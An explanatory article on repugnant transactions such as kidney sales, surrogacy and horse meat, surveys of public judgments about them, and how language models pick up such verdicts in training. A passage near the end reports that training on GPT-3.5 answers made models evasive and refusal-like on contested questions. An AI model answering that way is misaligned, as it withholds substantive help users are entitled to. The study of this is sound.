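# How language models learn and apply society's judgments about repugnant transactions

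## What a repugnant transaction is

A repugnant transaction is an exchange that some people want to make and that others, though not otherwise affected by it, think should be forbidden on moral or religious grounds. Paid surrogacy, kidney sales and prostitution are examples today, and lending money at interest was one for centuries. Economists and sociologists have long studied these judgments. Language models, the programs behind AI chatbots, have picked up versions of them from their training text, and people now ask the models for opinions on such exchanges or for help making them.

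The sale of horse meat in California is a simple example of a repugnant transaction. In 1998 the state's voters passed a measure that forbids anyone to offer horse meat for human consumption. It won by 60 percent to 40, with more than 4.6 million votes in favour. The economist Alvin Roth opens *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (2007) with this law and points out that it has nothing to do with food safety or cruelty to animals. Californians may still kill a horse if they have no reason to think a person will eat it, and may apparently sell the meat as pet food. The law stops some residents from eating horse meat because other residents can't bear the thought of them eating it.

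### The definition, part by part

The 2007 paper describes repugnant transactions more than it defines them. In its description, there are willing suppliers and willing buyers, but other people's aversion limits or prevents the trade. Roth's 2026 book *Moral Economics* gives a stricter definition, which is quoted in a review by the transplant surgeon Michael Rees that Roth (2026) reposts in *Moral Economics reviewed in American Journal of Transplantation*. Under this definition, all parties want the transaction, but other people believe on moral or religious grounds that it should not be allowed, even though they "can't detect that the transaction has taken place" until someone tells them.

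The first condition is that all parties are willing, which rules out murder for hire. In an interview with Thought Economics, Roth describes that crime as a lethal assault on an unwilling victim, with none of the structure of a repugnant transaction. Since the client and the killer are both willing, "all parties" has to include everyone on whom the deal directly acts. Willingness is less clear in other cases. Roth grants that addiction puts in doubt whether a drug buyer is willing in the sense economists usually intend, and opponents of kidney sales raise the same doubt about a seller who is desperately poor. People who disagree about such a trade may therefore disagree about whether it counts as a repugnant transaction. The 2007 paper includes slavery in its list of examples. Slavery fails the condition, though a contract in which someone sells himself into servitude would meet it.

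A transaction is repugnant only if the objectors want to stop other people from taking part, not just avoid it themselves. Roth notes that the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham described this impulse in 1780 and called it "antipathy". Bentham meant disapproving of an action because one is disposed to, whatever its effect on the happiness of the people involved.

The objectors' reasons must also be moral or religious, which is hard to verify because anyone with money at stake can use moral language. When life insurance was new in America, the president of a savings bank warned that its "anodyne of security" defied God's plan, under which fear of poverty taught people thrift. Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral* notes that the right kind of thrift included a savings account. The banker therefore had a financial interest in objecting, though he may also have been sincere.

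The most important condition is the last, that outsiders would not know of the exchange unless told. In *A Nobel Economist Explains Why Some Markets Make Us Uneasy*, Roth illustrates it with same-sex marriage, since nobody can tell that two people are married unless they let it be known, for instance by wearing rings. The condition is a rough test for the absence of ordinary harm. A neighbour who notices noise, crime or needles in the street has grounds for complaint even if he has no moral view of the trade. Some of the standard examples do poorly on this test. Street prostitution can change a neighbourhood, and a family that cannot afford a generator after a storm knows without being told that the price has gone up.

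### Disgust, harm, illegality and dislike

Repugnance is a technical term here, and its everyday meaning is misleading. Disgust alone keeps restaurants from serving a drink made from someone else's saliva, because no one would buy it. But California needed a referendum to ban horse meat because, as Stanford's *What happens when markets collide with morality?* (2026) explains, there was demand for it. A transaction can also be repugnant without being disgusting, as with a loan at five percent interest. Roth concedes that "unfair", "undignified" or "unprofessional" would be a better word for many of his examples.

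Repugnance is hardest to distinguish from objections to harm done to third parties. The paper's clearest case of repugnance without such harm is dwarf tossing, in which a large person pays to throw a small one, often in a bar. After the French interior ministry came out against it in 1991, some towns enforced bans. A performer who had made his living this way persuaded French courts to overturn them, but in 1995 the Council of State, France's highest administrative court, upheld the bans on the ground that the practice affronted human dignity. He then complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee, arguing that there was no work for dwarves in France and that dignity consists in having a job, but the committee sided with France.

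On Roth's reading, both bodies treated the repugnance as if it were itself a harm, a loss of dignity that everyone suffers. But if distress at hearing about an exchange counts as an injury, then every repugnant transaction injures all who disapprove of it, and none can be harmless. The 2026 wording avoids this problem by excluding harms that come only from learning about the exchange. Defenders of the ban have a better argument, that the spectacle changes how strangers treat other people with dwarfism. That would be an ordinary harm, and researchers could look for evidence of it.

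It is also common for a transaction to be harmful without being repugnant. American law punishes a supplier who pays a kickback to a company's purchasing agent, but almost nobody minds when airlines give frequent flyer miles to business travellers who choose their own flights and pay with their employer's money.

The law does not settle which transactions are repugnant either. Most societies prohibit some trades on moral grounds even where the trade would benefit both sides and harm no one else (Elias, Lacetera and Macis, 2015, *Markets and Morals*). But many repugnant transactions are legal. Most American states, for example, allow commercial surrogacy, which much of Western Europe bans. The legality of an exchange can also be unclear even when hardly anyone opposes it. In a kidney exchange, two patients swap donors because neither matches their own willing donor. A 1984 American statute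 forbids anyone to transfer an organ for "valuable consideration", and for years it was unclear whether a swap counted. Congress settled the question in December 2007, and according to Thought Economics the vote was unanimous in both houses.

Simple dislike is weaker than any of these. A dinner guest who offers to pay for the meal will probably not be invited back, but his hosts do not want the police to stop him from making the same offer elsewhere.

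### The act, the payment and the price

People can oppose the same sale for different reasons. One person may object to the act itself, another to paying for it, and a third only to the price.

Supporters of the horse meat law object to people eating horse meat, although the law bans its sale. Roth remarks that the law targets sales because restaurants are easier to regulate than home kitchens. A ban on a sale is therefore weak evidence about what its supporters object to.

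With kidneys, people object mostly to payment. Governments in the United States and Western Europe encourage organ donation and forbid anyone to pay for organs, but they allow donors to recover their expenses. Pope John Paul II praised donation as an act that builds "an authentic culture of life", but told transplant surgeons in 2000 that treating organs as items of trade is morally unacceptable because it uses the body as an object. Roth, however, describes an emerging consensus among Jewish legal authorities that a donor may accept compensation in some circumstances. Iran is the only country that permits kidney sales, according to Coy (2026) in *The Nobel Laureate Who'd Buy Your Kidney*.

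Kidney exchange is close to a natural experiment on this point, because donors still undergo surgery and get a benefit in return, but no cash changes hands. In 2006, one issue of the *American Journal of Transplantation* included both a report on exchanges in New England and a proposal to give donors a package of benefits that included $5,000 for pain and suffering. The payment proposal drew an editorial on its "moral cost", while the report on exchanges, which Roth co-wrote, drew no hostile reaction. The comparison is informal, and reactions in other countries complicate it. When surgeons carried out Europe's first kidney exchange in 1999, between a German pair and a Swiss pair, German news media denounced the German surgeon as an organ trafficker.

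People sometimes object to a trade even when it involves no money. Boston gives children priority at a school that an older sibling attends. Roth and his colleagues once proposed an assignment system that would in effect have let two families trade these priorities when each preferred the other's school. Both families would have gained, but the city rejected the proposal because people felt that sibling priorities should not be traded.

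When people object to a transaction because of the payment, they usually worry that a price turns a person or a body into an object, that money pushes the poor into choices they would otherwise refuse, or that permitting one sale leads to worse ones. The resulting rules can draw very fine distinctions. When the 2007 paper appeared, a woman in Massachusetts or California could legally sell her eggs for fertilization or donate them for research, but could not sell them for research.

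Price gouging means sharply raising the price of needed goods during an emergency. People object to the price rather than to the sale itself. They accept a shopkeeper selling generators at the usual price the day after a storm, but many will call him a profiteer if he triples it. People can also object to a price because it pays the recipient too much. In 2001 an American bioethics commission advised that when the subjects of a medical experiment may be poor, a review board can require the researchers to pay them less, so that the money does not sway them.

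### How the boundary moves

Charging interest on a loan was once widely repugnant, and in some places illegal. Banks now do it routinely, although scholars of Islamic law commonly interpret that law as forbidding it, and American states still cap the rate through usury laws. Indentured servitude, by contrast, was once accepted and is now repugnant. Many Europeans paid for their passage to America by signing away years of labour, but American courts now interpret the constitutional amendment that abolished slavery in 1865 as forbidding such contracts, even for people who want them. Both changes affected bankruptcy law. In colonial America, a court could jail an insolvent debtor or sentence him to servitude. Roth writes that legislators softened these penalties as debt came to seem less shameful and servitude more so.

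Life insurance has the best-documented history of the three. In the early nineteenth century, many Americans saw a policy as a bet on one's own death. Wives were among the firmest opponents, even though insurers meant to protect them. *Why has life insurance ownership declined* (Conversable Economist, 2017) quotes an insurer's 1867 booklet that collected their objections. Wives said that the money would seem "the price of your life" and that a husband who took out a policy would come home dead the next day.

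The sociologist Viviana Zelizer made this change of heart a classic case. Zelizer (2010), in *Human Values and the Market*, a translated reissue of her 1978 article, argues that many people first rejected life insurance as a profanation because it turned a sacred event into a commodity. By late in the century they had largely accepted it. Death had not become less sacred, and insurance had become a new ritual for facing it. From the 1830s, companies relied less on financial arguments and sold policies as an act of piety and fatherly love. By 1870 the preacher Henry Ward Beecher could say that the question was no longer whether a Christian might rightfully insure his life, but whether he could justify failing to. Reason repeats figures from Zelizer's book *Morals and Markets* showing that insurance in force grew from under $5 million at 15 companies in 1840 to almost $205 million at 43 companies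 in 1860.

The historian Sharon Ann Murphy gives moral attitudes a much smaller role in explaining the rapid growth of life insurance. A New York law of April 1840 let a wife insure her husband's life in her own name and protected the payout from his creditors, and other states followed. New mutual companies, which shared their profits with policyholders, needed little capital but many customers, so they advertised hard and sent out agents. By 1850, insurance in force was just under $100 million. In her later book, *Investing in Life*, Murphy also contends that earlier scholars exaggerated the clergy's opposition.

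The dates support Murphy's account of when sales grew. Insurers' records of dread and superstition come from 1859, 1867 and 1870, well after the boom of the 1840s, so Americans were buying many life insurance policies while many of their neighbours still thought there was something wrong with doing so. Zelizer may still be right about how the feeling faded, but purchases are a poor measure of moral objection because the people who buy and the people who object may be different.

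The objection also came back in the 1990s, during the AIDS epidemic, when entrepreneurs began to organize a market in which dying people sold their life insurance policies to strangers for cash. The buyer pays the remaining premiums and collects when the seller dies, so an early death means a larger profit. *The Inversion of Morals in Markets* (Quinn, 2006) describes how some people denounced this trade as an abomination and others called it a godsend to the dying. Life insurance had become respectable partly because beneficiaries were supposed to have more to lose than to gain from the death, and the resale market reversed that.

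Horse meat shows how the range of acceptable transactions can narrow. California's ban dates only from 1998, and in 2006 the US House of Representatives voted 351 to 40 for a bill against selling or transporting horses for slaughter as human food. The feeling behind these measures may be much older than the measures themselves.

### Verdicts, advice and transactions from a language model

Nobody could work out these judgments from the definition alone. Many places ban dwarf tossing, but Finland hosts a world championship in wife carrying, in which men race over an obstacle course with women on their backs. In 1990 Congress let companies trade rights to pollute, with little public fuss. A year later, a World Bank memo caused an outcry by suggesting that dirty industries move to poor countries. A society's judgments have to be learned case by case from what its members say and do, and a language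 model learns them mainly from what they write.

A language model's training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across a very large body of text. This text can include penal codes, sermons, economics papers and arguments on internet forums. A model that predicts well how a sentence about kidney sales will continue must have learned something about what different kinds of people say about such sales. At this stage it can continue the sentence in the voice of a bishop or an economist, but it has no settled position of its own.

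Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the model further on example answers, ratings of its answers, and written rules. They steer it toward an alignment target, the behaviour or values they want it to have, which they often set out in a published document. The model's behaviour may fall short of this target. Developers also teach most refusals, responses that decline a request, during post-training.

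A model can judge a repugnant transaction, give advice about it or carry out part of it. If a user asks how acceptable paid surrogacy is, for example, the model may give a verdict as a rating, a choice between options or a statement. It may also advise a couple in Spain, where surrogacy is illegal, on how the arrangement works in California, what it costs and which contract terms to watch. A model with access to email and a payment account could carry out part of the transaction by writing to an agency and paying the deposit.

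A model's moral ratings, advice and actions need not agree. A model might rate surrogacy as wrong and still give good advice to a couple seeking a surrogate, or it might decline to discuss the ethics of surrogacy but still book the clinic. A refusal to help is also poor evidence that the model would rate the transaction harshly, since the refusal may come from a rule about local law or from training meant to prevent a different harm.

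## Who objects to which transactions, and why

Deciding whether a language model judges kidney sales too harshly requires knowing how harshly people judge them. Economists and psychologists have measured this in surveys and experiments, mostly within the past ten years. None of the studies below involved a language model, but they provide human ratings to compare with a model's judgments, and some also show what people object to about a trade.

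### Fifty-one transactions compared

Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig (2021) made the widest comparison, in *What makes a market transaction morally repugnant?* They ran two online surveys, with 1,554 respondents in total, about 51 transactions, including kidneys from living donors, surrogacy, horse meat, price gouging, cigarettes, life insurance and loans at interest. Respondents judged how repugnant the transactions were and rated them on 21 other characteristics, such as how much anger or disgust they provoked, whether they harmed society and whether they affected the seller's dignity. The two samples largely agreed on which transactions were repugnant.

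The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, where Hertwig directs a research centre, reports in a summary with the same title that three transactions drew the strongest disapproval: selling the right to hunt endangered animals, selling brides and selling votes. Disapproval of these transactions reflects ordinary harm or doubtful consent as well as repugnance. Shooting a rare animal affects everyone who wants the species to survive, and a bought vote affects everyone who has to live under the winner. In the bride-price question, the woman's family takes money to let the groom marry her, so it is unclear whether she is willing.

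The researchers also asked how taboo each trade was. Alcohol, interest on loans and life insurance scored lowest, although many people once condemned the last two. Horse meat in a restaurant scored about the same as a kidney from a living seller, and price gouging scored higher than both.

Leuker and her colleagues used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups correlated ratings, to reduce the 21 ratings to five dimensions that underlie repugnance. The first, which they call moral outrage, combines anger, disgust, a lack of empathy for the people who make the trade, and a belief that the trade damages society. The other four are the wish to see a trade regulated, the sense that money cannot express what the thing is worth ("incommensurability"), the exploitation of disadvantaged people, and risks that the seller does not know about or cannot foresee.

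Moral outrage explains less about repugnance than it seems to, because someone who feels angry and disgusted at a trade and thinks it bad for society has more or less already condemned it. Exploitation and unknown risk are more informative because a government could do something about them. As Hertwig notes, two trades can be equally repugnant for different reasons, so protecting poor sellers will help with one while clear information about risks will help with the other.

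Ratings like these also don't establish cause and effect. People may condemn kidney sales because they think the sales exploit the poor, or they may call the sales exploitative because they already dislike them. To find out which, researchers have to change one feature of a trade and hold the rest constant.

Erkut and Kübler, in *Repugnant Transactions*, describe a laboratory experiment in which one participant could offer another money to take over an unpleasant experience. The researchers varied whether the experience was mild or severe and whether the person who received the offer had a real right to refuse it. Most people rejected the deal only when both the experience was severe and the other person could not refuse. The researchers found the same pattern when they gave people living in Germany short written scenarios about kidney sales. Hild and Schmidhäuser add a third feature, social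 and economic inequality between the two parties. They found that a low price increases opposition when the parties are unequal, and they suggest that a market designed to address this inequality may meet less resistance.

These experiments suggest that asking "Is it acceptable to sell a kidney?" without further detail is rather unhelpful. Respondents have to imagine who is selling, how poor she is and whether she could have said no, and their ratings depend on what they imagine. A researcher who asks a language model the same question will face the same problem.

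People's judgments also depend on their own position in the transaction. In the laboratory, neutral spectators judged the deals much as the vulnerable party did, while the party who made the offer was more accepting. Erkut and Kübler connect this with a German controversy about Jens Spahn, a former health minister who had publicly opposed commercial surrogacy and then became a parent through surrogacy abroad. A real right to refuse lowered opposition in all three groups and removed most of the difference between them.

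### Opinion and law in four countries

A country's laws are an unreliable guide to which transactions its people find repugnant. Leuker and her colleagues found that respondents in the United Kingdom thought both carbon emissions trading and the sale of permits to shoot rare animals highly repugnant, yet British law allows both.

Roth and Wang (2020), in *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets*, tested the link directly. They surveyed a little over 500 people in each of four countries about prostitution, surrogacy and global kidney exchange. They chose the countries because the laws are mirror images. Germany and Spain allow prostitution but not the other two, while the United States and the Philippines allow the other two but not prostitution. (There are exceptions, such as the legal brothels in parts of Nevada.)

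Global kidney exchange extends the swap between two incompatible couples across borders. Suppose an American needs a kidney and his wife is willing to give one, but her kidney does not match him and no suitable swap exists in the United States. In the Philippines, a woman would give her husband a kidney, but the couple cannot afford the operation. The Filipino couple travels to America, and each wife gives a kidney, unpaid, to the other's husband. The American patient's insurer pays for everything, including the Filipino couple's care after they return home. It can afford this because a transplant costs far less than keeping a patient on dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

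The American Society of Transplant Surgeons has endorsed global kidney exchange. Opponents, including a Council of Europe committee on transplantation, compare it to organ trafficking, and European rules now forbid it. Roth helped invent kidney exchange and has defended the global version in print, so he has a stake in how the public answers.

Respondents read three stories with the same characters. James and Erica live in a rich country, which was the United States for Filipino respondents and the respondent's own country for everyone else. Maria is a married mother in the Philippines. In the surrogacy story, Maria's husband is out of work, and she carries a child for the couple in return for a year's average Filipino income. Erica could have the child herself but does not want to because she works as a model. Roth and Wang made Erica fertile because some bans make an exception for infertility.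 In the prostitution story, James is unmarried, visits the Philippines regularly for work and pays Maria the same sum for sex. The kidney story is the exchange just described.

Respondents rated how ethical each exchange was from 0 to 100, where 40 to 59 meant "uncertain", and said whether it should be legal. The table gives each exchange's average ethical rating and legal status in each country, both from Roth and Wang.

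| Country | Surrogacy | Prostitution | Global kidney exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 45 (illegal) | 47 (legal) | 70 (illegal) |
| Spain | 46 (illegal) | 38 (legal) | 60 (illegal) |
| Philippines | 55 (legal) | 35 (illegal) | 63 (legal) |
| United States | 62 (legal) | 38 (illegal) | 72 (legal) |

At least three quarters of respondents in every country wanted global kidney exchange to be legal. Smaller majorities supported legal surrogacy, and the economist Mario Macis, who reviewed the paper before publication, writes for the Cato Institute that this support was above 60 percent in every country. Germany was the only country where a clear majority favoured legal prostitution. Spaniards were about evenly split, and most Americans and Filipinos opposed it. The American and Philippine bans on prostitution therefore have majority support, but the German and Spanish bans on surrogacy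 and kidney exchange do not.

People were still more likely to support an exchange if they lived where it was legal, by 19 percentage points for surrogacy, 17 for prostitution and 11 for kidney exchange. This could be because laws shape opinion or because opinion shapes laws, but four countries are too few to tell which.

Roth and Wang considered two explanations for the unpopular bans. The first is that a determined minority cares more than the majority. But on kidney exchange, supporters felt more strongly than opponents in three of the four countries. In the United States, 83 percent of supporters held their view strongly, compared with 61 percent of opponents. On surrogacy, the two sides differed little except in Germany, where supporters again felt more strongly. On prostitution, however, opponents felt more strongly in every country but Germany.

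The other explanation is that the bans once had majority support and attitudes have since softened. If so, younger people should be more permissive than older people. They were not, although attitudes may have softened in every age group at once. Roth and Wang suspect that professional or religious groups influenced the law while most people had no strong view, but their survey gives no direct evidence of this.

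The table also shows that judgments about ethics differ from judgments about legality. Germans gave surrogacy an average ethical rating of 45, slightly on the negative side of the scale, yet most of them wanted it to be legal. Many people evidently consider an exchange ethically dubious without wanting it banned, so they do not find it repugnant in Roth's sense. A researcher who asks a model whether surrogacy is ethical and compares the answer with a poll about legalization will find a disagreement caused by the difference between the two questions.

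Small changes to a story also affect people's judgments. In Erkut and Kübler's German scenarios, people found commercial surrogacy ethically acceptable on average. Roth and Wang's respondents may have held Erica's modelling career against her, or Maria's poverty against the couple. Germans rated their agreement that the couple was "using" Maria at 60 out of 100, and Americans at 45.

### Paying kidney donors

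Donors in a kidney exchange are not paid. In *Paying for Kidneys?*, Elías, Lacetera and Macis (2019) asked how public support changes when donors are paid, and whether people who object to payment would accept it if it saved enough lives. In late 2017 they surveyed 2,666 US residents, selected by a survey firm to match the adult population by sex, age, race and education.

Respondents first read a fairly long description of kidney failure, organ donation and the shortage of kidneys. Each then compared the current American system with one of eight alternatives in which donors are compensated. The alternatives varied in whether the donor got cash or a benefit such as a tax credit or tuition voucher, whether the amount was $30,000 or $100,000, and whether the patient or a public agency paid. Respondents chose between the two systems five times, under different assumptions about how many transplants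 the alternative would allow. The figures ran from 19,000 a year, roughly the actual number and about half of what patients need, to 38,000, enough for everyone.

Even with no extra transplants, 57 percent of respondents preferred to compensate donors, and about 70 percent did when there would be enough kidneys for everyone. About 46 percent favoured compensation at every level of supply, and 21 percent opposed it at every level, even when no patient would go without a kidney. Another 18 percent opposed it at first but changed their minds once the gain was large enough. Almost 40 percent of these switchers did so at the first increase, and 15 percent did so only when the new system covered the whole need. The remaining respondents either supported payment only while the gains were small or answered in no clear pattern.

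Most people in this survey gave the same answer regardless of the number of lives involved. They may still have cared about the patients. The economists point out that someone who feels strongly enough about the rules of a system won't change their answer when that number changes, even if they care about the people affected.

Support depended heavily on who paid. When a public agency paid, support rose from 64 percent with no gain in transplants to 77 percent with the full gain. When the patient paid, it rose from 49 to 63 percent. The gap of about 15 points between the two payers is as large as the effect of raising the number of transplants by 57 percent of the annual need, which is more than the whole shortage. The amount of money and whether it came as cash made no detectable difference.

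To find out why, the researchers asked a random half of the respondents to rate their system on six moral principles: whether it exploited donors, limited their autonomy, unduly influenced them, treated them unfairly, treated patients unfairly or violated human dignity. The main objection to letting patients pay was that it would be unfair to patients. Macis explains in a piece for the Cato Institute that many people think rich patients would get kidneys and poor patients would not. Accounting for the moral ratings shrank the gap between the two payers by about half.

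This worry is about poor patients, whereas ethicists mostly worry about poor donors. A public agency can pay every donor and still give the kidneys to the patients who need them most. Elias, Lacetera and Macis (2026) review the evidence on organs, surrogacy and price gouging in *The Morality of Market Exchanges*, and argue more generally that support for a system depends partly on whether it can separate how it pays suppliers from how it decides who gets the goods.

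Respondents lose nothing by giving a hypothetical answer, so the researchers added a choice with real money. They offered most respondents an extra dollar for permission to donate another dollar to a foundation that favours wider compensation for donors. Among people who had opposed payment at every level, 21.4 percent agreed, compared with 42.9 percent of the rest. Opponents were therefore more willing to give up a dollar for their view. But more than half of the others also refused, so a refusal is only a rough sign of moral conviction.

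The 57 percent figure probably overstates support among Americans in general, because everyone in the 2017 survey had just read about the organ shortage. In their earlier work on markets and morals, Elias and colleagues noted that people become markedly more willing to support a regulated organ market after reading about the shortage.

### The same objection for different reasons

People who agree that a transaction is wrong may have different reasons. Shreyans Goenka and Stijn van Osselaer studied how American-style liberals and conservatives view markets in the body, such as prostitution, commercial surrogacy and the sale of kidneys, blood plasma or eggs. In five studies, which they summarize for the American Marketing Association, both groups considered these markets wrong. Liberals objected that rich buyers exploit poor sellers and deepen inequality. Conservatives objected that putting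 a price on the body violates its sanctity and reduces it to a commodity.

The same division appeared in church sermons about prostitution. Relatively conservative pastors spoke more about the sanctity of the body, and relatively liberal pastors spoke more about the exploitation of those who sell sex. Liberals were more likely to sign a petition against prostitution if it stressed exploitation, and conservatives were more likely to sign if it stressed sanctity. A fundraising appeal to legalize commercial surrogacy also worked better with each group when it answered that group's concern. Liberals preferred laws that punish only the buyers, which makes sense if the seller is a victim, while conservatives preferred to punish both buyers and sellers.

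Both groups object, but not equally. In *Who finds what repugnant and why?*, Leuker, Samartzidis and Hertwig found that conservative respondents judged the 51 transactions more repugnant overall. So did religious respondents, people who regard some goods as sacred, and people who think certain acts are wrong whatever their consequences. People who value market efficiency judged the transactions less repugnant. In the kidney survey, too, conservatives were more common among people who opposed payment at every level.

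In the four countries Roth and Wang studied, religion predicted opposition much more clearly than social conservatism did. People who attended services at least once a week were less likely to want an exchange to be legal, by about 10 percentage points for surrogacy, 15 for prostitution and 8 for kidney exchange. With religion and other characteristics taken into account, calling oneself a social conservative made no reliable difference.

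Whether a model matches people's reasons is a separate test from whether it matches their ratings. A model could give kidney sales the same score as the average American but always explain that score by citing the exploitation of the poor, leaving out what a large part of the country thinks is wrong with such sales.

### Taboo trade-offs

Some people who oppose payment no matter how many lives it saves seem to object to weighing money against lives at all. The psychologist Philip Tetlock calls this a taboo trade-off, a choice between money and something people believe should have no price, such as a life, a child or a vote. He contrasts it with a tragic trade-off, a choice between two sacred things, as when a doctor can save only one of two patients.

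*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) reports an experiment that compared tragic and taboo trade-offs. Each of the 228 participants read a story about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. In the tragic version, Robert can save either Johnny, a five-year-old who needs a liver transplant, or another boy who is just as ill. In the taboo version, he can either save Johnny or keep a million dollars for the hospital's other needs. The researchers also varied which option Robert chose and whether he found the decision easy or thought about it for a long time.

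Readers of the taboo version were angriest when Robert kept the money. More surprisingly, they also thought worse of him if he hesitated before saving Johnny. In the tragic version, readers thought better of him if he deliberated for a long time. Apparently they expect a decent person to agonize over which of two children to save, but not over whether to save a child or keep a sum of money. In the first two experiments, taboo trade-offs provoked both outrage and what the researchers call moral cleansing, in which people who have merely contemplated such a choice look for ways to reaffirm their own values.

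Hospitals routinely make choices of this kind, since a million dollars spent on equipment and doctors also saves lives. Those lives don't appear in the taboo version of the story. Part of the outrage may therefore depend on how an author describes the alternative, and people will be more receptive to a defender of kidney payments who talks about patients on dialysis than to one who talks about market efficiency.

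The experiment may also help explain a small result from the kidney survey. Respondents who opposed payment at every level finished the questionnaire faster than those who always favoured it and those who changed their minds. Elías and his coauthors read this as a sign of judgment by principle, which earlier research had found to be quicker than weighing consequences. The result would also be consistent with respondents thinking the question didn't deserve much deliberation. Speed is weak evidence for either explanation, since people may also answer quickly because they are in a hurry.

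If readers dislike visible hesitation over a taboo trade-off, they may also dislike a chatbot's balanced list of the pros and cons of selling a kidney, whatever conclusion it reaches. But Tetlock's participants judged a hospital manager, and they may expect something different from a machine.

These taboos can look firmer in one survey than in another. The essay *Tetlock and Taboo* reports that 90 percent of the people Tetlock surveyed opposed markets in organs and adoption, yet a majority supported paid donation in 2017. Opinion may have changed in between, but differences in how the surveys presented the issue could account for much of the gap. Tetlock asked about markets, while Elías and his coauthors explained the shortage first and then asked about a regulated system.

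### Gaps in the human data

These studies cover few countries. The Philippines is the only one outside Europe and North America, and its sample was unusual, with half the respondents aged 18 to 24 and nearly two thirds holding a college degree. None of the studies covers Iran, where kidney sales are legal. Large international polls, such as the World Values Survey and Pew Research Center surveys, cover many more countries but ask about only a few transactions.

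The studies also describe few transactions in detail. Leuker and her colleagues covered 51, but described each in about a sentence. Roth and Wang wrote fuller stories, but only three, and everyone read them in the same order. Their table has twelve averages across four societies, and a model could come close to all twelve without having learned much about any of the societies. An average also doesn't show how divided a public is. A rating of 45 may mean that nearly everyone is unsure, or that half the country approves and half is appalled.

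People can misjudge opinion in their own society. Erkut and Kübler's German participants believed that others would condemn kidney sales and surrogacy more than they themselves did. A model that has learned what people say about public opinion could overstate disapproval in the same way, so its answers to "Is this acceptable?" and "Do most people find this acceptable?" need to be compared with separate human figures.

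Finally, opinions change. In a survey on sudden price rises, Macis and his coauthors found that supporters and opponents of free pricing moved closer together in their moral judgments after a few minutes of reading about the trade-offs. Years of public debate might change opinions more. New York legalized commercial surrogacy only in 2020, after progressive politicians argued on both sides in the legislature. Roth and Wang published their survey that summer, and the kidney survey is now nine years old. If a model released this year disagrees with either survey, the model may be wrong, or opinions may have changed since.

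## How a language model acquires a verdict on a transaction

A chatbot that answers "selling a kidney is wrong" could have learned that verdict from its pretraining text, from the example answers and ratings used in post-training, or from both. The experiments described here traced opinions on immigration, party politics and a friend's bad cake through training, but none traced this verdict, so applying their results to kidney sales is partly inference.

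### Laws, sermons and economists' papers

A model's pretraining text probably contains the 1984 American statute against paying for organs, the Pope's address to transplant surgeons, news reports about organ traffickers, appeals by patients' groups and papers by economists who favour payment. The balance of views in this text is unlikely to match public opinion, because people who write about kidney sales usually have a professional reason to, and crime reporters cover the worst cases. Most of the Americans whom Elías and his coauthors surveyed would compensate donors, but probably few of them have published anything on the subject. The training text may therefore contain much more condemnation of kidney sales than a survey of the public would find, though confirming this guess would require counting the relevant documents in a real training corpus.

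A base model, trained only by pretraining, can imitate any of these writers. If a prompt asks "Is it wrong to sell a kidney?" and doesn't specify a speaker, the model will tend to produce the kind of answer that usually follows such questions in its training text, which may vary with the language of the question. This follows from how pretraining works, but how far a given base model leans toward condemnation, and which documents cause this, has to be measured.

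### Example answers and ratings

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked how this affects a model's opinions in *Value Drifts*. They fine-tuned four base models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on two public collections of examples. As training went on, they asked each model 550 questions about subjects such as immigration and abortion, and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

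The examples changed the models' stances quickly. When the researchers trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real users' conversations with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, the probability of a neutral answer about immigration rose by 38 percentage points and came close to its peak after 9 percent of the training steps. Training the same model on Alpaca, a collection of mostly machine-written tasks, hardly changed the probability of a neutral answer but made supportive answers 15 percentage points more likely.

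Bhatia and colleagues think training on WildChat made models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give evasive answers that resembled refusals. If they are right, a model could learn to say that kidney sales are "a complex issue" from examples that never mention kidneys. Its neutrality would reflect GPT-3.5's evasiveness more than any division in public opinion.

Developers usually follow fine-tuning with preference optimization, which trains the model toward the answers that raters preferred. In the same study, a standard set of preference data changed the models' stances less than fine-tuning had. The researchers call the changes minimal, which slightly understates them, since one method raised support for action on climate change by 27 points, though most shifts were much smaller. They explain that the preferred and rejected answers in such data usually express nearly the same values. If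 a rater compares two answers that both disapprove of kidney sales and picks the clearer one, the model learns to be clearer and keeps its disapproval. When the researchers built a data set in which the paired answers took different sides, preference optimization changed the models' stances considerably, by an amount that depended on the algorithm.

Real example answers often disagree. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what a model learns from conflicting answers. They selected survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They built eleven training sets, ranging from entirely one group's answers to entirely the other's, and trained three base models on them.

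On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training mix. A model trained on a 70–30 mix, for example, typically sided with the larger group in more than 70 percent of the answers that matched either group. On questions left out of training, the models leaned the same way but less strongly. Reasoning before answering kept them closer to the training mix. The questions came from opinion surveys and did not concern repugnant transactions, but the same process could lead a model trained on a modest majority of disapproving examples to disapprove of kidney sales nearly every time.

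Whether later training can undo such a lean depends on the method. Liu and colleagues trained one Llama model to favour either party's answers, to varying degrees. A second round of fine-tuning on a roughly balanced set removed even the strongest preferences. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over the other, left the preference largely in place unless the new data clearly favoured the opposing side. For some starting points, training sequences that included a form of reinforcement learning could not restore the balance with any mixture of data.

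Developers also train models on written rules about how to behave, but none of these experiments included such rules. A rule against helping people trade organs might also make a model judge the trade more harshly, though this too is an inference.

### The influence of the starting model

Companies often adapt a model that someone else has trained, so it matters how much of the original model's character remains. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied this with a question about politeness. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The model chooses from eight replies, which are four descriptive words and their negations. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to choose an indirect reply such as "not amazing".

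The researchers used an existing mathematical account of how people make this choice. It assigns each reply a total value:

total value = (weight on information × information) + (weight on kindness × kindness) + (weight on image × image)

Information is how well the reply conveys the true opinion, kindness is how good it makes the listener feel, and image is how well it presents the speaker as, say, honest or considerate. The higher a reply's total value, the more often the speaker should choose it. The researchers could therefore work backwards from a model's choices to estimate how much weight it gave each of the three at successive points in training.

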